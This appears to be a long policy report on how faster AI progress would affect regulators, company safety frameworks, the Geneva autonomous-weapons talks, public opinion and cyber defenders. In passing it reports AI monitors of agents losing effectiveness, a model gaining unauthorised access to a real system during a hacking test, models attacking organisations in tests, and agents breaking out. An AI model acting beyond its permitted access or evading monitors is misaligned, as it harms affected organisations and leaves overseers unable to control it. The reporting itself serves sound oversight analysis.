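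This also limits the value of early experience. Some of what AISI learned about chatbots in 2024 helps little in judging agents that work alone for hours, so losing a few months of that year might have done little harm. Experience of how companies behave after an incident, or of which test results turn out to be misleading, probably stays useful for longer.

### Models that are harder to oversee

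Testers need more and more skill, and governments are still building that skill. When an AI agent carries out a long task, companies commonly use another AI to monitor it. The monitor reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and tries to catch anything harmful. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* described how this kind of oversight might weaken, based partly on 25 interviews with experts. By December AISI had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening in the newest models, some faster than AISI had expected.

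A tester who has spent two years learning to read models' reasoning may therefore find the skill less useful just as models become more dangerous. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

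Some invented numbers show how this changes the effect of a speedup. Suppose an institute is 6 points short of the skill needed to judge the best models. The skill needed rises by 10 points a year and the institute's skill rises by 12, so it catches up in three years. If the institute's skill grows only with calendar time, a six-month shift forward in AI progress adds 5 points to the shortfall, and catching up takes five and a half years. If AI progress instead becomes 1.25 times as fast, the skill needed rises by 12.5 points a year and the institute never catches up.

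The result is milder if half of the institute's learning comes from studying new models and so speeds up with them. The institute then takes four years to catch up after the shift and six with the rate increase. In both versions the delay is much longer than the six months by which AI moved forward, because the institute was gaining on AI only slowly to begin with.

Regulatory skill isn't measured in points, and an institute may not be gaining ground. If AISI is already falling behind, a speedup only makes it fall behind sooner or faster. AI tools might help it learn faster, but the companies building the models could use the same tools.

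### Learning inside AI companies

Companies have more staff and computing power than AISI and need no permission to examine their own models, but they can still be slow to notice incidents. In January 2026, during a hacking test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. An evaluation partner had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company did not discover the unauthorised access until August.

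Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three similar incidents, but the search missed some tests with internet access. It came across those tests while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then used software to search roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other case as serious. The search could be very fast, but the seven months went by because nobody knew there was anything to search for. In that time, Anthropic developed both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

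Companies record part of what they learn in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the protections it will add if a model has them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and made its first major revision 13 months later, in October 2024. OpenAI took 16 months, from December 2023 to April 2025. No parliament had to approve these changes, but a company has to apply a framework to real models before it can see which parts don't work. If a generation of models lasts six months, a 13-month cycle spans about two generations, or nearly three if progress is 1.25 times as fast.

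The 2024 revision of Anthropic's framework also required the company to reassess a model once the effective computing power behind it had grown fourfold, or once six months of improvements in training and use had accumulated. The earlier limit was three months. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. If progress became 1.25 times as fast, six months would contain as much progress as 7.5 months did before, so the company would have to reassess models every 4.8 months to keep the same level of protection.

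Frameworks can also check for a danger at the wrong moment. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that recent progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially as risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. A framework whose strictest checks come just before release would miss those risks. AISI wants to work with the companies to develop better practices, which might later inform formal technical standards.

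## Treaties and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A government can enforce its laws only on people within its reach, so a company or an army abroad can build what those laws forbid. To prevent this, governments have to agree on rules. Their longest attempt to do so for AI concerns *autonomous weapons*, which, once activated, find and attack targets without human intervention. Diplomats began discussing these weapons in Geneva after a decision in 2013. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start drafting rules and gave themselves two years, but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding.

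### Thirteen years in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose separate protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They began quickly. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Third UN meeting opens April 11*, the subject first came up at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, and the convention's members agreed to discuss it that November. The agreement covered only discussion, and the UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists one informal meeting of experts a year from 2014 to 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017.

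The convention's members hold a review conference about every five years, where they can give a group of experts a stronger mandate. In December 2021 they failed to do so. Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* that many countries wanted a ban, but the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among those opposed. Two years later the members asked the experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore set out what the rules might contain, but not whether they would be binding.

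The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had little formal time. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a meeting in September 2026 that the group had met for ten days a year over three years, besides many informal consultations. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript of his speech. The convention's 2025 annual meeting, which set the dates for 2026, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

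More meetings might not have helped much, because all 128 members decide by consensus and any one can block a decision. The UN General Assembly decides by majority. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* suggests that governments chose the convention for the talks partly because of its consensus rule. The experts also worked on the understanding, stated in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government could accept a paragraph for two years and reopen it in the last week. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

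The experts still agreed on more than ever before. Their report describes what an autonomous weapon is and requires human control and judgement to ensure that its use complies with the laws of war. Even the description had taken years. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that most states wanted to drop the word "lethal", because a weapon that only injures people or destroys property raises similar problems, while China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. Another reason for the delay, according to the American delegate, was that the technology kept advancing. If so, faster AI progress can both lengthen a negotiation and leave less time for it.

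### Russia, the United States and one word

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war and wants each state to decide how to keep them under human control. The United States asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies, with more sessions each year and voluntary exchanges about national practices. The Science Diplomat reported in November that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

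About 100 countries went into the November conference wanting binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that little of what they wanted remained by the end. (Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome.) At around two in the morning on the last night, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate". The Russian delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

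AI changed far more than the talks did over these 13 years. In November 2013, according to UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, no fully autonomous weapons were in operation, and the most advanced American prototype could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier. A computer beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, a month before the third informal meeting. ChatGPT launched 11 months after the 2021 conference failed. In June 2025, 117 Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airbases. People chose the targets, but according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, a drone that lost contact with its operator could finish its attack alone. AI proved the Riemann Hypothesis in the month the diplomats agreed to start drafting.

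Brazil's ambassador said in November that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The talks keep calendar time because members set meeting dates months or years ahead. If AI progress runs 1.25 times as fast from now on, the two years of drafting will contain 30 months of progress at the ordinary pace.

It is less clear that a speedup would cost the talks very much. An extra six months at the old pace gives diplomats five more days of formal meetings, and what they lack is the consent of Russia and the United States. If that consent is never going to come, faster AI takes nothing away from them. The loss is larger if consent depends on something with a date of its own, such as a change of government. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one a year later,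 after a presidential election, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. (It opposed binding rules in 2021 too, under a different president, so an election may not be enough.)

A speedup could also make consent harder to get, because armies are reluctant to give up weapons they already rely on. ABC News reports that militaries in a few places have used drones that strike independently, but that such drones are not yet widely adopted. With faster AI progress, more armies would probably have them by 2028, when the draft is due.

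### How long earlier treaties took

Thirteen years without a treaty is long but not exceptional. The table lists five treaties that governments concluded. In the table, the warning is the event that made the danger clear or, for the Non-Proliferation and mine ban treaties, the first organised call for action.

| Treaty | Warning | Signed | In force | Warning to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine ban | October 1992 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 5 years |
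| Partial nuclear test ban | March 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 10 years |
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 13 years |
| Chemical Weapons | April 1915 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 78 years |

These examples are all successes, so they make treaty-making look faster than it is. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus, agreed to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. It has still not produced a text.

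The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took as long to reach after the first warning as the Geneva talks have lasted, despite its reputation as a fast treaty. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the warning in 1974. In March 1985, governments agreed on a general framework with almost no obligations. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Formal talks on the protocol opened in December 1986 and took only nine months.

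Those nine months were possible because few companies made the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The protocol also needed only 11 parties to enter into force, provided they accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption.

The last stage of the test ban talks went even faster. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people in many countries began calling for an end to testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in October 1958 but could not agree on inspections. In August 1962 the two Western governments proposed banning all tests except those underground, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspecting the site. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. The Cuban Missile Crisis followed in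 October. The three governments met in Moscow the next July and agreed on a similar text in ten days.

So only three governments had to agree, they had a draft to start from, and all three could go on testing underground, which they did for decades. They finished quickly partly because they left out the question that had held them up.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that more states can acquire a weapon while diplomats negotiate limits on it. In 1958 Ireland proposed limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and the final treaty recognised every state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear power, including China. When negotiations take ten years, negotiators have to accept much of what exists by the end. If nuclear technology had spread faster during those years, they would probably have had to accept more nuclear powers.

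Chemical weapons took the longest to ban because governments wanted to prohibit possession as well as use. In 1925, ten years after the first large gas attack, many states agreed not to use gas in war, but they could still stockpile it. Talks on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1968 and lasted 24 years. A state can hide a stockpile in an ordinary-looking factory, so the negotiators had to design inspections that would find it without exposing companies' trade secrets.

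The mine ban did not require consensus. In May 1996 the members of the convention under which autonomous weapons are now discussed tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to sign a ban by the end of 1997, and more than 120 did so 14 months after the invitation. The United States, Russia and China did not join. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty.

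Bruun and colleagues note that states could take the same route with autonomous weapons. Løvold thinks the states that are serious must now do so. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks between different forums, and India values the convention because it includes the major military powers. A treaty without those powers would take far less time but leave out most of the countries that build the weapons. It might still influence those countries by making the weapons disreputable, as treaties sometimes do.

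### The Manchester Compact

A treaty on the most advanced AI models would need few parties, because most of the leading developers are American and the strongest competitors are Chinese. That is an advantage, but it also gives the US and Chinese governments an effective veto over any agreement. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI but needs the support of both governments.

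On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20, a group of the largest economies, will agree to under Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for it: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public good and be kept from criminals. Burnham said that self-improving AI had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

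The 2027 G20 Summit will be held on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost 12 months from now, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin the following week. If AI progress sped up, the summit and those duties would both fall further behind it by the same amount. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings together all 193 member states, also has fixed dates. It first met in July 2026 and will not meet again until May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

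Politico's reporting, as summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), presents Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis, as Burnham's model. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the G20's leaders met for the first time two months later, and in April 2009 they agreed in London to set up the Financial Stability Board. The declaration was quick because it needed no ratification. The detailed rules on how much capital banks must hold came in December 2010, and banks had until 2019 to comply fully. A compact in Manchester could likewise be only the start of the work.

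Brown also had a crisis that frightened every government present. Burnham starts from a less promising position because the G20 works by consensus and its members have already endorsed a different approach. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September 2026 all of them, including Britain, backed American-led principles that favour existing regulators and rules aimed at demonstrated harms. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* points out that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than a country with none.

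A summit date isn't entirely fixed, since leaders can call an extra meeting. In March 2020 the G20's leaders held one by video 15 days after the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic. But leaders can agree on something detailed at such a meeting only if officials have already prepared it.

### Building a way to check

Four general principles need little checking, but a limit on how fast or how far companies may develop AI would need a great deal, because each government would fear that the others were secretly carrying on. Most proposals for checking rely on monitoring computing power, since training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could store occasional snapshots of the model they were training, so that inspectors could later check how a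 company had used the chips. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods of checking, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers, but that many of the technologies had not yet been built or seriously tested.

No system exists for verifying an AI treaty, so nobody has measured how long one takes to build. In arms control, the time has varied widely. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and inspections began the following July. Inspectors mainly had to visit declared sites and count missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to get from signature to its first inspections, while officials wrote procedures and trained inspectors. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests called for a worldwide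 network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Thirty years later, the network works well but is still incomplete, and the treaty has never entered into force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

Based on these precedents, inspectors might start visiting large declared data centres within a year of an agreement. Monitoring devices attached to existing chips would probably take several years to design, test and install, because each side would want proof that the other could not falsify the devices' readings or use them to steal secrets. Security features built into new chips would take longer, since they help only once those chips have replaced most of the old ones.

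This delay matters because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months. Suppose that pace continues, a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and a verification system takes four years to build. By the time the system is ready, about 156 of the same chips will be enough to train the model. With a six-month shift, 93 will be enough, and with a rate increase of 1.25, only 55. Inspectors might easily find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but 55 would fit in an ordinary office building.

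Governments can shorten the delay by starting technical work before they agree on a treaty. In 1976, seismologists from several countries began working out how to exchange data on nuclear tests, and they ran large trials before the complete test ban was ready to sign 20 years later. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked for similar early work on tools for pacing AI development. Such work needs money and engineers but no treaty, and Russia cannot veto it.

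### Whether an earlier shock brings an earlier treaty

An optimist can reply that most of these years were wasted, because diplomats talk until something frightens their governments and then finish quickly. On this view, if faster AI progress brings the frightening event forward, it also brings the treaty forward, and the only loss is some unproductive meetings.

Whether the optimist is right depends on how far the preparations have got. Suppose officials need 30 months from now to prepare drafts and verification methods, and the final talks, which follow a shock, take 12 months. If the shock comes at month 36 and the danger arrives at month 54, the treaty is ready at month 48, with 6 months to spare. If both come 6 months earlier, the preparations are finished just as the shock comes, so the margin is still 6 months and the optimist is right. If both come 12 months earlier, the shock comes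 at month 24, but the talks cannot start until month 30. The treaty is then ready at month 42, just as the danger arrives. If AI progress instead speeds up by a factor of 1.25, the margin is only 1.2 months.

The test ban gives this reply some support. If the missile crisis had come six months earlier, in April 1962, the partial draft would not yet have existed. But President Eisenhower had suggested a partial ban in 1959, so the three main parties could probably have written a draft in time. They had been negotiating for more than three years by April 1962, and would have been much less prepared for a crisis in 1955.

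The ozone case is more doubtful. British scientists discovered the hole because they had been measuring ozone at the same Antarctic station since the 1950s, and governments had already agreed on the framework convention when they reacted to it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks were not based on the hole, because nobody had yet established its cause. If he is right, the years of research and negotiation since 1974 did more to produce the protocol than the shock did.

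A shock can also have the opposite effect. The gas attack of April 1915 horrified people, but within months the other side was using gas too. A shock brings a treaty closer if it makes the governments whose agreement is needed fear the technology itself, but not if it mainly makes them fear that their enemies will have more of it. The Ukrainian drone attack of 2025 probably caused mainly the second fear. The AI incidents of July 2026, in which models attacked real organisations during tests, are closer to the first case, because every government has reason to fear a system that its own developers cannot control.

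If such a fear does spread, years of slow preparation will be more useful than they seem now. Diplomats writing rules for autonomous weapons could start from the description and requirements that the experts agreed on in September 2026, while those writing rules for frontier AI would have much less to work from. Burnham's office has promised that AISI will publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami later this month.

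## Public understanding from ChatGPT to the 2026 midterms

An elected government is more likely to act on a frightening event if it also frightens voters. If voters become alarmed because of what AI does, faster AI progress alarms them sooner and little is lost. But if people need years to hear about a technology, form a view of it and learn enough to choose between policies, faster progress leaves them less time to do so. The best evidence comes from American polls, although few pollsters asked about AI in the same words before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

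### A jump and a plateau

The most useful long series comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentages from its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
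|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The latest survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small movements since 2023 probably don't reflect real changes in opinion. Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that the first survey was worded slightly differently. It used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition.

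Of the 15 points by which concern rose, 14 came in less than eight months, after people noticed something. Steady growth would have added about three points a year. Concern then stayed flat for three years while AI went from GPT-4 to Mythos, so it did not follow the abilities of the best models either.

It is hard to say exactly what people noticed. Pew carried out its 2022 survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the launch had no visible effect at first. Over the next few months, tens of millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, and two open letters made the news. The first, in March 2023, asked companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The second, in May, was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Pew did not ask its question again until the summer, so its figures cannot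 separate the effect of the letters from that of the products.

Either way, this looks like a triggered process that takes only a few months. With a six-month shift, the jump would have come about six months earlier and the public would have lost very little, which supports the optimist. The plateau is harder to interpret because Pew asks only which feeling is stronger. Someone who was slightly worried in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

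Other polls show less consistent trends. Gallup's surveys with Bentley University found that attitudes towards AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). In May, nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The polling firm YouGov found that, compared with March 2025, more people feared AI would end the human race, but fewer expected it to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry.

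The same events also affect people differently. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups had seen the same products and much the same incidents. Part of the difference probably comes from party politics, including the change of president in January 2025, which happened on a fixed date.

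Opinion differs even more between countries. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that Gallup polled adults in 37 countries and found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them. Faster AI progress may therefore alarm Americans sooner but not voters elsewhere, whose governments would also have to agree to a treaty.

### Hearing about AI and understanding it

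Awareness of AI has spread quickly. Pew found that the share of adults who had heard a lot about it rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025. The share of Americans who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Daily use rose from 14% to 21% over the same seven months.

People hear about AI partly because new products appear, which happens faster when AI progress speeds up. The rest of their exposure depends on schools, employers and friends. If public awareness grew only with calendar time, a model released six months earlier would arrive when the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI was about 4 percentage points lower.

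Knowledge is much harder to measure. In Pew's December 2022 survey, only 30% of adults recognised AI in all six everyday examples. Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. Her team avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias" and often includes a "not sure" option. On some questions, up to a fifth of respondents or slightly more choose it.

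Experience with AI seems to help people form an opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 Americans in February and March whether AI's effect on the country would be positive or negative. Of those who did not use AI, 23% were not sure, compared with 5% of heavy users. Heavy users were also less negative (34%, compared with 46% of non-users), although this may be because people who dislike AI avoid using it.

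Using a chatbot every day teaches people little about how to regulate the company that makes it, and people can answer most policy polls without that knowledge. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On another question, which offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

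Politicians can conclude from these answers that voters want a law, but not which law they want. A voter who supports "safety standards" might be satisfied with either the MONITOR Act or the much weaker FRONTIER Act, so a legislator who chooses the weaker act may never lose votes over it.

Voters have never needed to understand the details of policy. Few people can judge the rules on aircraft maintenance, so they rely on parties, journalists and campaign groups to do it for them. This makes the general public's slow learning about AI less of a problem, but these intermediaries also have to learn. They have had decades of accidents and investigations to learn from in aviation, but are still arguing about which dangers of AI are real.

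The poll questions are also easy to misread. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival", and 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a lower figure from a different poll. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, taken around the start of June, in which only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. These results don't contradict one another, because people can reasonably be concerned about something they think is unlikely, but only the 27% figure measures how many people expect extinction.

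### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Other people in the industry gave similar warnings that month, and the subject filled the news. By the third week of September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) had found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

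If opinion followed events closely, it should have moved a lot that month. YouGov did describe concerns as rising quickly, but two questions that pollsters had also asked earlier in the year showed little or no rise:

- In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. At the end of September it was 53%.
- In February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A YouGov poll in May put this at 71%. In October it was 64%, in an AP-NORC poll that Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covered.

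The three pollsters who asked about the speed of AI worded their questions differently, so they could miss a rise of a few points. But if the warnings had changed many minds about the pace of AI, the polls should have shown some sign of it by October. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before Coxon resigned and before OpenAI's agents broke out in July.

The warnings may also have made people think about AI more often. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle, in which an alarming event makes a problem suddenly prominent, people then realise how much they would have to give up to solve it, and interest fades while the problem remains. Downs thought that after the cycle, the problem would still get more attention than it had before.

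It is too early to say whether this has happened since September. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that even in late October, less than 0.5% of voters in a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, and 3% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll named AI as the country's most important problem. In Jain's June survey, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. So the concern of 2023 has lasted three years, but for most people it has never become a priority.

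### AI in the midterms

The day after the 3 November vote, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, called it uncontroversial that AI had not decided many votes, but they thought the dispute over data centres was intense enough to change policy in many of the contested areas.

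Others saw a larger effect. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victory partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

This result and the figure of less than 0.5% can both be accurate, because the two polls used different questions. The *Times*/Siena poll let voters name any issue, and they named the first one that came to mind. The exit poll mentioned AI and data centres, and people readily agree that an issue matters when they have just been reminded of it. It also combined AI with data centres, which people often oppose because of their electricity bills. Neither figure shows how many people would have voted differently, and Hashim's verdict is probably closer to the truth.

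Politicians paid more attention to AI than these priorities suggest. Hashim and colleagues report that the Democrats' campaign committee included AI and data centres in its suggested messages for allies in almost half of the key contested House races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects in Democratic advertising spending, just ahead of crime. Paul Christiano, who once judged that a few days of acceleration did little harm, appeared in a campaign advertisement in Montana to warn that AI might cause human extinction.

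Most of the rise in concern about AI had happened by August 2023, but according to Hashim and colleagues, AI affected almost nobody's vote in 2024. More than three years passed between the change in opinion and an election in which many candidates mentioned AI.

Older research suggests this is not unusual. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with how government policy had changed a year later. Policy had moved in the same direction in 43% of cases, in the opposite direction in 22%, and not at all in a third. It followed opinion more reliably when the change was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. The change in opinion on AI was large and has lasted, but the issue wasn't prominent until recently.

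If every AI milestone had come six months earlier, OpenAI would have disclosed its agents' break-out in January 2026, and the September warnings might have come in March. Voters would then have had about eight months instead of two to think about the warnings before the election, and in many states they could have questioned candidates before the parties chose their nominees. This is the strongest argument for optimism about a speedup, because earlier warnings give people more time before a fixed date.

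A speedup that begins now has the opposite effect. The next federal election is on 7 November 2028, 23 months away. With a six-month shift, AI will have made 29 months of ordinary progress by then. Progress at 1.25 times the ordinary rate gives almost the same result. Voters may be better informed about AI, but they will be choosing a government for a more advanced stage of AI.

### Models the public does not see

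The optimistic argument depends on people becoming alarmed sooner if the danger arrives sooner, as Christiano suggested when he wrote that waking people up a week earlier might even have helped. This happened with ChatGPT because anyone could try it, but it is less likely when a company keeps its strongest models to itself.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They say both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than any they have released and that have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Some want future frontier models to stay inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones.

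AI companies were already holding models back by the summer. Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better than earlier models at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and that the company trains many experimental models it never intends to release. On 1 September, OpenAI said that it would soon release Astra widely but would at first reserve the model's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Most users could therefore try Astra without seeing the hacking abilities that made it dangerous.

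In the earlier example, the warning comes at month 24 and the response is ready at month 54, 6 months before the danger. Suppose the danger comes from a model inside a company, while the public's warning comes from a released product. Suppose also that all research inside the companies happens six months earlier, but the companies hold products back longer, so these still come out on their old dates. The warning still comes at month 24 and the response is still ready at month 54, but the danger now arrives that same month. If progress inside the companies instead becomes 1.25 times as fast, the danger arrives at month 48 and the response is 6 months late. When the warning also came earlier, the response was only 1.2 months late.

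Even a speedup that is uniform across all AI research can advance what companies have more than what the public knows. Voters then lose time, just as they do when the warning has already happened.

Mills counters that the public can already see how powerful the unreleased models are. They produced many of the autumn's mathematical proofs and were behind some of the industry's worst security incidents, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. People can react to such events without access to the models.

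People can react only to what they hear about, though. A company decides when to announce a proof, and may take months to discover an incident, as Anthropic did with the unauthorised access of January 2026. Most voters also get less warning from a proof that most mathematicians can't read than from a program that writes their child's homework.

Keeping a model internal protects people from criminals who would misuse it. Many voters might welcome such a policy, since Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worry more about AI agents acting by themselves. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The policy does much less to protect people from a model that escapes its developers' control, and it makes that danger harder for outsiders to notice.

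Companies could describe their internal models regularly, as Anthropic did in August, or governments could require them to. Without such reports, the public depends on employees who talk to journalists or resign. Coxon's resignation drew a lot of attention, but people had to take a stranger's word about systems they couldn't try.

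## Defences against AI-enabled attacks and Project Glasswing

When a company withholds its strongest model from general release, the public gets less warning, but defenders may get more time to prepare. If a new model is unusually good at breaking into computers, its developer can first give it to the people who maintain important software, so that they can find and repair flaws before criminals have anything comparable. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

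### The defenders' window

The *defenders' window* is the time between when defenders can first use a dangerous capability and when attackers can. It is a response window in which defenders get the capability itself as well as a warning about it.

Suppose the leading developer gives defenders a capability at month 12, and another developer makes it available to everyone at month 18, so defenders have a six-month window. If progress shifts six months earlier, these dates become months 6 and 12, and the window is still six months long. If progress instead runs 1.25 times as fast, they become months 9.6 and 14.4, and the window shrinks to 4.8 months.

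This assumes that followers lag only because they have research left to do. If they spend half of the six months waiting for chips that arrive on calendar time, making research 1.25 times as fast shortens the window only to 5.4 months. Slow processes on the attackers' side therefore give defenders more time.

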